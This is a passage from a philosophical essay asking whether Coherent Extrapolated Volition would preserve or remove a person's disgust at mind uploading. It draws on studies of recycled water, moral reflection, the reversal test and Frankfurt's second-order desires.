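| Sewage after skimming, soil filtering and fine filtering | 0.88 | 2.71 | 5.82 |
| Sewage after boiling, evaporation and condensation | 1.26 | 4.06 | 6.57 |
| Bottled spring water | 9.00 | 8.79 | 9.45 |

Treatment made almost no difference to the unwilling group. They rated no form of treated sewage above 1.6 but gave tap water 5.31, although tap water has usually been sewage at some point too. When the researchers asked what more could be done to make the filtered water as acceptable as spring water, 209 people gave answers that could be categorized. About a quarter of them said that nothing could, including 76 percent of the 25 unwilling people among them. Fifteen percent of the answers were requests for less information, from people who would have preferred not to hear where the water had been.

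Rozin and colleagues distinguish two ideas of contamination. Some people think of it as material, a physical residue that filtering or boiling can remove from the water. Others think of it as spiritual, an essence the water has acquired that no filter can remove. Carol Nemeroff, one of the researchers, told Live Science that engineers can remove the contaminants from the water but can't "unhook its original identity as sewage". Facts about purity can relieve only the material worry. Time doesn't reduce the spiritual one much, since leaving the water underground for ten years instead of one raised comfort by an average of 0.59 points.

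In a second study, 432 undergraduates rated how uncomfortable they would be sipping water from a glass that had been contaminated, then emptied, washed, sterilized with heat and refilled. On the scale, 0 was the comfort of sipping fresh spring water and 100 was as uncomfortable as anything they had experienced. Discomfort averaged 9.0 when the contaminant was a harmless trace of cyanide, 26.9 when it was a sterilized cockroach and 47.2 when it was HIV already sterilized for an hour. Cyanide is ordinarily the deadliest of these in a glass of water, so the students were not simply ranking the contaminants by danger.

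The water studies probably understate how much knowledge can reduce disgust. The travellers who answered the questionnaire had only the researchers' word that the water was pure, and they may reasonably have trusted a tap they had used for years more than a process they had just read about. The extrapolated Helen would *know* that the procedure was safe. The treatments also came in a fixed order, and nobody had to drink anything. Still, distrust can't explain why anyone would ask for less information, or how people reacted to the fudge.

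Brandt believed that facts could change aversions because he had read the research on psychotherapy. But therapists combine facts with much else, and Sennett objects that Brandt had no right to credit the facts alone with changing desires. Rozin's own case illustrates the difficulty. According to Penn Today's *A squirmy, slimy, crunchy new potential staple of the American diet*, he would probably drink the cockroach juice himself, but he has also eaten about eight kinds of insect and recommends exposure as the way to get past disgust. Exposure differs from information, even if people often get both together.

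More knowledge will therefore probably remove part of Helen's revulsion, and all of it if she is like the people who were satisfied by a certificate. If she is like the unwilling group, she may keep both her preference and her revulsion even after learning everything about how uploading works.

### Who condemns uploading

Studies of uploading have mostly measured who objects to it, and have less often tested what would change their minds. Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies in 2018, the last of them with 303 Finnish students. In that study, concern for purity, sensitivity to sexual disgust and familiarity with science fiction each predicted people's judgments when the researchers held the other two constant. Together they accounted for about 9 percent of the variation. The best model in any of the four studies accounted for about a third.

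Later work linked other traits and beliefs to people's views of uploading. Laakasuo et al. (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, found that Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, approve of uploading more. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, surveyed 1,007 people and found that their sense of meaning in life and beliefs about an afterlife also predicted how they judged it.

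The science fiction result may not support the argument from information. People who have read a lot of science fiction about uploading mind it less, so Helen might too if she read more. But people who already like the idea may choose to read such books, or the books may accustom readers to uploading without informing them. The second explanation is plausible because the books are fiction about a technology nobody has. In the pilot study, people with more education were no less inclined to condemn the scientist. People who enjoy analytical thinking condemned him less, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for concern for purity.

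The main limitation of these studies is that they compare different people at one time, while the argument is about how one person changes when she learns something. People who keep snakes know more about snakes than other people do and are less afraid of them, but this doesn't show that a lecture on snakes would cure anyone's fear. The lecture might give some listeners new things to fear.

One of the 2018 studies came closer to testing information directly. Laakasuo and colleagues gave 221 library visitors different versions of the story, which varied in whether they described how the scientist felt once he was inside the computer, and whether his heart kept beating after his brain activity stopped or stopped as well. Neither difference changed how harshly people judged him. The researchers had also replaced the injection with a capsule, in case the needle had disgusted people, and the purity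 result still held.

This is mild evidence against the argument. The story versions differed by only a few sentences of added information, and all of them already said that the scientist woke up. Participants also rated how disgusting or dirty his actions were at only 2.7 out of 7 on average, so most of them had little disgust to lose. Somebody as revolted as Helen would be unusual in this sample, and the group average could easily hide how the facts would affect her.

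### Facts that create disgust

Knowing more can also produce disgust. Small children will often drink juice after someone has taken an insect out of it. According to Rozin and colleagues, ideas of contagion appear somewhere between the ages of four and six. A child seems to need to understand that something invisible can stay behind in the juice before she can be disgusted by it.

Adults can acquire new disgust in the same way. Rozin's team asked a geologist, Robert Giegengack, about the water supply, and he calculated that every glass of water drunk in Europe contains at least a few molecules that once passed through Adolf Hitler. This is true and harmless, but some people would rather not have heard it. The researchers suspect that people accept tap water partly because they don't know, or don't think about, where it has been.

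Brandt's procedure readily counts disgust of this kind as rational, since it accepts any aversion that would "survive or be produced by" repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin (1991) describes a man who wants tripe for dinner but would stop wanting it if he pictured its origin vividly and often enough. Hubin doesn't see why this should affect what the man eats tonight. He makes the same point about wanting to spend one's life with somebody, a desire that might not survive knowledge of every thought the other person has ever had. The facts may destroy such a desire only because the person is squeamish or insecure, and Hubin sees no reason to expect that they would cure the squeamishness instead.

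Suppose Helen's brother likes the idea of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues noted in 2018 that the most realistic methods of mapping a brain require cutting it into thin slices. If he watches this process in close-up forty times, he may well come to feel as Helen does. By Brandt's definition, his new aversion is rational and his old desire was irrational. But watching a heart operation forty times in close-up might also put him off surgery he needs, and few people would conclude that he had been irrational to want it.

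Brandt can't exclude the close-ups as irrelevant because, as Piper explains in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he has no independent test of relevance. For him, information is relevant to a desire if and only if it changes the desire. Piper's example is a drinker who reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and still wants to drink himself into oblivion. By Brandt's test, what he read is irrelevant to whether his desire is rational. The close-ups are relevant because they do change desires. And if Helen's revulsion doesn't respond to the fact that uploads live happily for centuries, that fact is irrelevant to her case.

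Hubin also denies that a person has any reason to act on an aversion that the facts *would* produce but that he doesn't yet have. If Hubin is right, the brother can go ahead. CEV is more exposed to the problem, because it acts on aversions people don't yet have. But if the brother says he doesn't want his squeamishness about brain slices to decide the matter, the AI should discount it, as it should discount Fred's hatred.

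The philosophers David Velleman and Don Loeb also object to theories like Brandt's on the grounds that the effect of the facts depends on how someone presents them. The water survey supports them. People rated bottled water that came from a filtered tap at 8.42 and tap water at 6.98, though the two are essentially the same. Opponents of water recycling call it "toilet to tap", which is accurate in a sense. The language used can matter too, since people tend to react less emotionally to a foreign language than to their own. Asking for an "ideally vivid" presentation doesn't tell a designer which of these presentations is ideal.

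What happens to the scientist in the uploading story can be described in two ways. In one, tiny machines replace his neurons one at a time, each neuron's work continues in a computer, and he wakes up there. In the other, tiny machines destroy his brain piece by piece while a computer assembles a replica, and his corpse drops to the floor. The words "replica" and "he wakes up" arguably take a side, but it is hard to describe the ending without doing so. An extrapolated Helen who knows everything about the procedure must still have that knowledge in some form, and the form could easily determine whether she shudders.

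A designer might try to avoid the choice by giving her the facts in every form. The different presentations might balance out for a calmer emotion, but probably not for disgust, because one cockroach spoils a glass of juice, while a drop of juice doesn't make a plate of cockroaches appetizing. The University of Chicago Magazine quotes Rozin as saying that negative events have an "almost uncancelable quality". If Helen sees one gruesome film and nine cheerful ones, she may remember the gruesome one.

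A more promising approach is to ask what Helen needs to know to understand what she is choosing, which was Sobel's reason for wanting people informed. The man who orders tripe is choosing a taste and a meal, so he needs a vivid idea of those, but only a rough idea of the slaughterhouse unless he cares about what happens there. If Helen cares only about her future life, she needs a vivid idea of a day inside the computer much more than of the slicing. If she cares about what happens to her body, the slicing is part of what she would be choosing, and the AI can't justify hiding it from her on the grounds that it would only make her squeamish. But this approach relies on knowing what she cares about, so the facts alone don't determine which facts should be vivid.

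### Knowing where disgust comes from

The AI could also explain to Helen that disgust evolved to keep her ancestors away from disease. Refusing a safe drink is far less harmful than swallowing a deadly one, so an emotion that errs on the side of refusal would have served them well. Rozin and colleagues similarly describe the sense of contagion as a mental shortcut that limits the damage from infection but sometimes misfires, as it does with recycled water. Nothing in this history would have made disgust accurate about the ethics of computers. An argument like this, which uses the evolutionary origin of a reaction to discredit it, is called an evolutionary debunking argument. Daniel Kelly's book *Yuck!* (2011) is the best-known attack on disgust along these lines, and May lists it with Nussbaum's work among the arguments that disgust is morally irrelevant or unreliable.

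If Helen thinks uploading is wrong *because* it revolts her, the argument is serious. Disgust can work normally without being a reliable guide to what is wrong. She would need a reason to think her disgust is more accurate about uploading than its history suggests.

But Helen's judgment may not depend on her disgust. Kelly wrote that disgust can have "dramatic effects" on moral judgment. May disagrees, citing a meta-analysis of published and unpublished experiments in which induced disgust had a small effect at best. He thinks his argument and the attacks on disgust's reliability work best in combination. That is true against Kass, who openly rests his case on repugnance. But May's argument weakens those attacks in Helen's case, because the less her disgust contributed to her judgment, the less of that judgment she has to give up when she learns that disgust is unreliable.

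Defence against germs may also be the wrong history, since condemnation of uploading was associated with sexual disgust and not with disgust at germs. Laakasuo and colleagues suggested, very tentatively, that people may be condemning the treatment of a mind as an object or instrument. If that is what Helen's revulsion responds to, an AI that told her it was a leftover defence against germs would be misinforming her. Many philosophers with no interest in disgust think it is wrong to treat a person merely as an instrument. And even on Kelly's view, societies have attached disgust to norms that have little to do with disease. A revulsion acquired that way is about as reliable as the norm behind it, and the biology of infection cannot show whether that norm is any good.

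Learning the history of disgust seems to leave the feeling largely unchanged. The people in *Head versus heart* already knew that science didn't support their refusals. Helen might find the evolutionary explanation fascinating and still feel ill.

The story gives her even less reason to give up her preference. People like sugar because their ancestors needed calories, and nobody thinks less of cake for that reason. Like the person who won't eat oysters, Helen need not make any claim that the story could discredit. But if she says she doesn't want it because her stomach is warning her of something, her preference depends on a claim, and the story gives her a reason to reconsider it.

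### Would the copy be Helen?

The argument from information also assumes that Helen has a false belief. Laboratory tests can show that water is clean, but if she refuses uploading because she thinks the copy would feel nothing or would be somebody else, no test can currently show that she is wrong.

The question of whether the copy would be conscious may at least have an answer. The copy's own word is poor evidence, since a good enough copy of Helen would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was. But a superintelligent AI might find a theory of consciousness that answered the question, and the extrapolated Helen would then know the answer. If the theory implied that uploads feel nothing, she would have an excellent reason to refuse, and her disgust would have led her to the right choice by luck.

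It is harder to say whether the copy would be *her*. Even if Helen knows what happens to every neuron, what the copy remembers, and what its life is like, she can still ask whether she will be the one living that life. Some philosophers hold that she would have no more facts to discover, and would only have to decide how to talk or what to care about. If they are right, her belief that the copy wouldn't be her is not an error that knowledge could correct. Knowing all the facts, she could then either look forward to the copy's life as her own or regard it as a stranger's.

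Her objection resembles the objection to recycled water. Some people refuse the water because of where it has been, however pure it is, and Helen rejects the copy because it began as a copy, however closely it resembles her. The resemblance between the two objections doesn't show that she is thinking magically. Most people would agree on reflection that a drink's history doesn't matter if it leaves no trace, but they don't think this about people. If someone replaced Helen's husband with a perfect duplicate, she could reasonably say that this was not the man she married. An AI that dismissed every objection that evidence can't change would dismiss this one along with the refusal to drink clean water. To tell them apart, it needs a view about when history matters.

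Some evidence suggests that doubts about survival do not drive most condemnation of uploading. Laakasuo and colleagues found that people anxious about death judged uploading favourably, and concluded that participants probably saw it as a way of extending life rather than dying. The story encouraged this view because the man in it woke up after being uploaded. Many of those who disapproved had apparently accepted that he survived, so proof that uploads survive would give them no new reason to change their minds.

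If the AI can't determine whether the copy would be conscious, it has to extrapolate at least two Helens, one who learns that uploads are conscious and one who learns that they aren't. The Helen who learns that they aren't would refuse to be uploaded. If the other Helen would refuse too, the AI can act on the refusal without knowing whether the copy would be conscious. If she would accept, Helen's volition has a wide spread, and the AI can't use her present revulsion to determine which of the two is better informed.

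## What faster and longer thinking does to disgust

Even if Helen knew every fact about uploading, she might need a year to work out what she thought of them. CEV's second condition, that people "thought faster", would give her that year. Yudkowsky illustrates it with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see and prefer a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear.

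The person in this example only gets more time. But Yudkowsky also includes cleverer thinking, which could come from more computing power or more neurons. The condition could mean that Helen has longer to think, reasons better in the same time, or has a larger or altered mind. More time doesn't guarantee better reasoning, because a person can keep repeating the same thoughts. A mind with ten times as many neurons might reason superbly but have little in common with Helen. Psychologists can study how extra time and good reasoning affect ordinary people, but they have no greatly enlarged human minds to study.

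### Minutes in the laboratory

In a common view of moral judgment, people have a quick emotional reaction first, and slower reasoning sometimes overrules it. If Helen condemns uploading because of a quick reaction, she should condemn it less after thinking about it.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had participants read about adult siblings who have consensual sex, which people tend to condemn whatever arguments they hear. Participants then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and some had extra time to think about it. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had the extra time. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection will correct disgust, because it suggests that people who stop to think respond to how good an argument is.

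The result has not replicated. Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani* reports that the original sample was 142 people from a Harvard study pool, which leaves only about 35 for each combination of argument and time. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time affected how acceptable they found the incest. In the second, with 717, the strong argument was only very slightly more persuasive than the weak one, and extra time did not increase the difference.

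Paxton and colleagues also asked people to solve three short math puzzles before judging moral dilemmas. The puzzles, known as the Cognitive Reflection Test, have tempting wrong answers, so solving them was supposed to put people in a reflective mood. Those who did the puzzles first gave more utilitarian judgments, meaning they were more willing to accept whatever produced the best overall result. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to repeat this experiment, and both failed.

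Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, studied repugnance more directly. They asked 1,501 people recruited online about transactions that many find repugnant, such as buying and selling kidneys. Half had to answer within a time limit, which was 35 seconds for the longer scenarios, and the other half had to wait that long before answering. Persson and Tinghög had predicted more aversion under time pressure but found no effect on repugnance. The time limits were strong enough to affect how the same people divided money, since those in a hurry preferred equal shares more often.

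However, *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports that people who do well on the reflection puzzles are less inclined to treat incest as a moral matter. Politics, education, age and sensitivity to gut feelings did not fully account for the link. Like the surveys on uploading, though, this study compares different people, so it doesn't show how one person changes when she thinks for longer. Reflection can also strengthen a prohibition. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but not more sensitive to consequences. If Helen believes that nobody should treat a mind as a thing, thinking about her reasons might make her condemn uploading more firmly.

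In *Liberating Reason From the Passions* (2012), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues studied reappraisal, which means interpreting a situation so that it provokes a weaker emotion. Across three studies, people read moral dilemmas about behaviour they would probably find disgusting. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do We Make Moral Judgments?*, those who reappraised the stories in a detached, logical way were less likely to judge them by intuition.

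This is better evidence that people can reduce their disgust by thinking than that thinking will reduce it. Someone who reappraises has already chosen a view of the case that will make her feel less. Suppose Helen practises seeing the limp body as an empty house whose owner has moved. She may stop shuddering, but she hasn't learned that the body *is* like an empty house. She could equally practise seeing it as a murdered woman, and shudder more. Brandt excluded artificially induced relaxation from his cognitive psychotherapy, and a designer who counted deliberate reappraisal as "thinking faster" would be allowing something similar.

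If an AI extrapolated everyone as a habitual reappraiser, it would also favour one side of a political dispute. Feinberg, Antonenko and colleagues argue in *Gut Check* (2013) that liberals reappraise their disgust more than conservatives do, and that this helps explain why the two groups disagree about purity. The extrapolation would therefore probably move conservatives' judgments about purity towards those of liberals. The designer could attribute the change to longer thought, but it would come from a habit already more common among liberals.

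All these experiments are very short compared with the reflection CEV has in mind. Two minutes is enough to consider somebody else's argument once, but too short to think of a reply, find that the reply fails, talk to a friend and notice a month later that you have been assuming something false. The experiments also mostly measured judgments, so they leave open whether people felt less disgust or would have chosen differently for themselves. Years of reflection might still weaken Helen's revulsion, but the experiments remove what looked like the best experimental support for expecting this, since the hoped-for effect of a little reflection turns out to be tiny or absent.

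People who have spent years on the subject are a more realistic comparison, though they are not a random sample. Kass thought about repugnance for much of his career and still felt it, while many philosophers who have thought about enhancement for as long see nothing repugnant in it. Long reflection evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same view, at least at ordinary human speed.

### Reflecting on repugnance

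If Kass used those years well, he adjusted his principles and his judgments about particular cases until they fitted together, as Rawls did with principles of justice. Rawls called the end state reflective equilibrium. In *Bioconservatism, Bioliberalism, and Repugnance* (2009), Roache and Clarke apply the method to revulsion at human enhancement, the use of medicine and technology to raise people's abilities above the normal level.

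They describe a stalled debate about human enhancement. Bioconservatives such as Kass hold that enhancement is wrong in itself and that the law should ban or severely restrict it. Bioliberals hold that it is neither wrong in itself nor unusually risky. When bioliberals ask what exactly enhancement would destroy, bioconservatives often answer that the question misses the point. Francis Fukuyama, for example, says humans have an essential quality that deserves respect, which he calls "Factor X", but concedes that there is no simple way to say what it is. This doesn't persuade bioliberals, so neither side can change the other's mind.

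Roache and Clarke reject two views of moral intuitions. Kass seems to think that reason should sometimes simply defer to repugnance, while the philosopher Peter Singer would discard moral intuitions altogether because they evolved for life in small groups. Against Singer, Roache and Clarke point out that intuitions can expose a bad argument. In an example by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a woman wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless he uses her kidneys for nine months. Almost everyone thinks she may disconnect herself, and Thomson used that reaction against the argument that a fetus's right to life must outweigh a woman's right to decide what happens to her body. A reaction to uploading might also expose a bad argument.

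Arguing against Kass, Roache and Clarke list signs that an intuition may be misleading. It may be inconsistent, hard to articulate, at odds with a person's more basic beliefs, or about a situation far from everyday life. They think revulsion at enhancement shows several of these signs. They also suggest that familiar biases contribute to it. For example, people judge an outcome more likely when a case of it comes easily to mind, and *Brave New World* comes to mind much more easily than any story about enhanced and unenhanced people living in harmony. They conclude that there is "wisdom in reflecting on repugnance", and that bioconservatives should examine their reaction and bioliberals should not dismiss it unexamined.

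The signs are weaker evidence against Helen's reaction than they first appear. Kass would expect deep wisdom to be hard to put into words, so he won't accept that difficulty as a sign of error. Uploading is far from everyday life, but that makes enthusiasm for it as doubtful as revulsion. The bias about *Brave New World* affects how likely people think a bad society is, but Helen could be confident that a world of uploads would be peaceful and pleasant and still recoil from joining it.

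*Reasons reflection and repugnance* gives a better reason for caution. It argues that intuitions have authority only because of long reflective training, in which a person repeatedly checks her reactions against her reasons. An experienced nurse who feels that something is wrong with a patient has had thousands of chances to find out when that feeling is right. Helen has never had a chance to check her revulsion at uploading, because nobody has ever been uploaded. On this view, her repugnance is a legitimate reason to be careful, but it isn't enough to settle the question.

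Suppose she keeps reflecting. She believes that what matters in survival is that her mental life continues, but she also judges that uploading would be a horrible thing to do to herself. Since uploading would continue her mental life, the belief and the judgment fit together poorly, and she could revise either one.

She might keep the principle. She notices that she would accept an artificial heart or hip, or an implant to replace a few damaged brain cells. She looks for a number of cells at which replacement would become horrible and can't find one. She decides that the corpse in the story caused her reaction to the whole procedure, and she discards the judgment. The feeling may linger, as it does for people who won't drink clean water from a glass that once held a cockroach.

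Or she might treat her revulsion as a fixed point, a judgment so firm that any principle in conflict with it must be wrong. She already treats other judgments this way. If a clever argument implied that torturing someone for fun was permissible, she would reject it before finding the mistake. So she revises her principle, and now holds that what matters is the continued life of this particular animal, body included. The new principle permits the artificial hip, because the animal survives the operation, but forbids uploading. She has to accept some vagueness about how much of her brain a surgeon could replace, but most concepts have vague edges. Her beliefs fit together as well as if she had discarded the judgment.

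The method doesn't determine which route she takes. That depends on how firmly she held the principle and the judgment when she began, and perhaps on whether she thought about hips or torture first. An AI that gave her unlimited time and perfect logic would make her more likely to reach *some* equilibrium. To work out which one, it would also need information about how much weight she gives to simple principles relative to firm reactions, and she may have no settled answer. In that case, more thinking leaves it indeterminate whether her revulsion survives.

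Long reflection may also wear down a revulsion whether or not the thinker finds anything wrong with it. In *The Paradox of Conservative Bioethics*, published in The New Atlantis, Yuval Levin argues that taboos depend on not being open to debate, and that people don't generally spell out the reasons for them. As Roache and Clarke quote him, a taboo that has to compete with other options in open debate "slowly ceases to exist". A couple who seriously discussed the pros and cons of selling their daughter would already have lost something, even if they decided against it. If Levin is right, the extrapolated Helen might give up her revulsion because she had spent so long treating it as a hypothesis. Levin still concludes that conservatives must join the debate, since otherwise they can't influence policy in a democracy. Helen is not trying to influence policy, so she has less reason to accept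 the loss. An AI could partly guard against it by checking why her revulsion faded and counting only the changes she could trace to a reason.

### The reversal test

Better reasoning includes noticing one's biases. Status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are, is especially relevant to people who are revolted by change. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord argue that much opposition to human enhancement comes from this bias.

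They review evidence that the bias is widespread. In one survey, economists asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers used to a very reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it, while 5.7 percent chose the cheaper and less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 percent preferred to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8 percent wanted the reliable one. It is hard to believe that each group happened to live where the service suited it.

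To detect the bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people to reverse the proposed change. Suppose doctors had a safe and affordable treatment that would make everyone a little more intelligent. Helen finds the idea repugnant and thinks it would make the world worse, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. She should then imagine a treatment that would make everyone a little *less* intelligent. She will probably find that repugnant too, which commits her to thinking that human intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Intelligence could have had a wide range of levels, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if the present one were. Helen therefore needs to explain why the present level is so good. If she can't, she has reason to suspect that she favours it because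 it is the present level.

One way to pass the test is to appeal to transition costs, the costs of getting from one state to another. The United States might reasonably keep its system of measurement even though the metric system is better, because changing every road sign and machine tool would be so expensive. Bostrom and Ord accept a similar argument against making everyone four inches taller, since it would bring no obvious benefit and clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people as they are. They think the argument is weak against raising intelligence. Schools would have to revise their curricula, but they already do that, and the transition costs would arise only once while the benefit would be permanent.

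Because people's estimates of transition costs may be biased too, Bostrom and Ord add a second test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage exactly with a permanent gene therapy, and nearly everyone would want them to. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were because the therapy will still be working. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to stop this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why the same rise would have bad consequences when doctors produce it directly.

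Helen could reply that the human level of intelligence is valuable because it is the human level. Michael Sandel, whom Roache and Clarke discuss at length, objects to enhancement as a "drive to mastery" that loses sight of people's abilities as gifts. Someone who values given limits in this way has a reason to dislike changes in both directions. Levin describes taboos as guarding the borders between the human realm and "those of the beasts and the gods", so a person who took such borders seriously would recoil from crossing either one. Two-sided revulsion may therefore come from a belief about boundaries rather than from mere attachment to whatever exists.

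This reply meets the burden only if Helen can give some reason why the boundary matters and why it is where it is. Bostrom answers that human nature also includes a susceptibility to murder, racism and disease, and few people want to preserve those just because they are human. The President's Council on Bioethics ran into a similar difficulty over lifespan. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people should then want to undo some of the past century's gains. It said that it would not favour doing so and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there. Sandel is in a stronger position. He objects to parents controlling what their children are like and seems to want them to have less control than they have now, so Bostrom and Ord allow that his view may meet the burden.

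The poisoned water case is harder for a defender of human limits, because it ends with people above the normal human level and she has to say whether that is regrettable. She could coherently say that it is, but that deliberately damaging people's brains would be worse, and Bostrom and Ord concede that the difference between acting and allowing may matter morally. But she then gives up the claim that enhancement would have bad consequences overall, unless she also thinks a painless and harmless way of returning to the old level would be an improvement. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that defenders of the status quo can meet the test's burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

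The reversal test is of limited use for Helen's original problem. It works on things that come in degrees, such as intelligence or lifespan, and Helen cannot be slightly less uploaded than she is now. It also applies to judgments about what would be good overall, rather than to personal attachments. Bostrom and Ord discuss an experiment in which students received either a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate and could then swap. About 90 percent kept what they had. They may simply have become fond of it, which Bostrom and Ord say need not be irrational. Helen would need to explain a judgment that the world would be worse with smarter people in it, but she can be fond of the mind she has without showing that it is the best possible one.

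### The enhanced judge

Suppose Helen is as revolted by having her mind enlarged as she is by uploading. Under CEV, finding out whether she would still be revolted if she thought better may involve consulting a version of her with more neurons. If the enlarged Helen says that she was silly to worry and that having more neurons is wonderful, the present Helen has a reason to distrust her, because she was afraid of becoming someone who would say that.

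The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes an extreme case in which a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", has a brain the size of a galaxy and all the information there is. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, which compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he can at least see the point of, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has turned into an alien with Joe's childhood memories.

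Galaxy Joe's own confidence doesn't help show whether enhancement improved his judgment, because people who are given new values will usually be glad to have them. If a surgeon rewired Helen to care only about paperclips, she would be grateful, because she would judge the operation by her new values. So we should expect the enhanced Helen to approve of enhancement whether it had improved her judgment or merely replaced it.

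Disapproval from an enhanced Helen would be more informative. If she had a far larger mind, enjoyed all its advantages and still concluded that nobody should enlarge their mind this way, she would be speaking against her own condition. The present Helen could take that as strong confirmation of her revulsion.

But if we never trusted an improved mind, we would keep every mistake that only an improved mind could correct. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. They could not have foreseen science, novels or jokes, so any who rejected the idea out of disgust would have turned down a great deal they could not imagine. Similarly, a seven-year-old boy may be sincerely disgusted by kissing, but nobody thinks he should distrust his adult self's opinion of it. Growing up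 will change him profoundly, yet Bostrom and Ord point out that people don't regard growing up as bad for children.

These examples are persuasive partly because the people judging them are all adult modern humans. They are products of both changes, as the enlarged Helen is a product of hers, and naturally approve of the result. Still, the examples show that a mind can change enormously without its earlier self having been right to fear the change. Helen can't reject the enlarged version's verdict just because it comes from an enlarged mind.

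One way to use better minds without just obeying them is to separate finding an argument from judging it. A person can often check a proof that she would never have found. The enlarged Helen could look for facts and contradictions that the ordinary Helen has missed, and an ordinary Helen with plenty of time could decide what to make of them. Carlsmith's gentler ideal resembles this second Helen. He imagines himself as a ghost who can go anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but who isn't much cleverer than he is and can't alter itself. He trusts the ghost more because it is so limited. For the same reason, a designer should treat more time and a larger mind differently, since Helen has much less reason to distrust what she would think after fifty years than what she would think with a brain fifty times as large.

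A weakness of this division of labour is that a much cleverer Helen might be able to talk the ordinary Helen into anything. The AI could check for this by having the cleverer Helen argue the opposite side as persuasively as she can. If the ordinary Helen would be just as convinced by whichever case she heard, her agreement shows only that she is persuadable.

Some of the enlarged Helen's reasons may be too complicated for the ordinary Helen to follow. Yudkowsky counts such a verdict as very distant and would let it block an action more easily than prompt one. If unimaginably advanced future selves attached huge value to cheesecake for incomprehensible reasons, he writes, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy existing cheesecakes. By the same rule, a verdict Helen cannot understand could be used to prevent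 her upload but should not be used to bring it about.

The rule favours the status quo, so it invites the suspicion of status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord raise about people. Yudkowsky can reply that the rule is based on how unreliable very distant extrapolations are and doesn't assume that things are best as they are. But if the enlarged Helen is right and the ordinary Helen is dying, caution will deprive her of the life she could have had as an upload.

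## What becomes of disgust in the people we wish we were

People have desires about which desires to have, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires. A smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't, and a bored husband wishes he still wanted to go home. In a 1971 passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt accepted that other animals have motives and make choices, but thought the ability to form second-order desires was "peculiarly characteristic of humans".

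Lecture notes from MIT explain Frankfurt's example of two addicts who both crave a drug. One of them wants not to want it, but his craving is too strong for him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about his own addiction. He may want the drug and also want to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

CEV's third condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", depends on desires like the first addict's. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and made up that justification. It would also find that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. As the AI extrapolates him over the years, Fred stops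 believing in celestial beings but wants even more to be free of hatred. With less hatred, the extrapolated Fred rejects the murder and is horrified that he planned it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

Fred's later horror matters only because he already wanted to lose his hatred. If an AI extrapolated a devoted mother into someone who loved her children much less, that version of her might also look back with dismay at the money she had spent and the sleep she had lost. We wouldn't conclude that the mother's volition excludes looking after her children, because she never wanted to love them less.

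### Ruth and Tom

Disgust can work like Fred's hatred, but it doesn't have to. Surgeons have given Anton eyes that see in the dark and an implant that stores everything he reads. Ruth and Tom, who share an office with him, both find him revolting. Ruth is ashamed that she wipes her hand after shaking his, because her grandfather used to do the same after shaking hands with a black colleague. Tom regards his revulsion as part of his decency. He thinks people who feel nothing when surgeons rebuild a healthy body will soon feel nothing when employers demand such surgery. He is worried that he has begun to enjoy Anton's company.

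Suppose Ruth and Tom know the same facts and have thought about them for equally long. An AI then works out what each would be like as the person they wish they were. The same idealization removes Ruth's revulsion but makes Tom's stronger than it is today, because the man he wishes he were would not have softened towards Anton.

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they wish they were. By that definition, Tom's wish is just as humane as Ruth's, even though the word "humane" makes Ruth's sound like the right one.

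Their wishes could also rest on mistakes. Perhaps Ruth is mostly afraid that her younger colleagues think her backward, and perhaps Tom is wrong about what employers will do. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says we may want things that we wouldn't want to want if we knew more. The AI therefore has to work out how knowing more would change people's wishes about their disgust, as well as the disgust itself. It also has to find out exactly what they wish. Ruth might not mind feeling disgusted as long as it never affects how she treats Anton. In that case the AI should discount her preference for avoiding him, but has no reason to remove the feeling.

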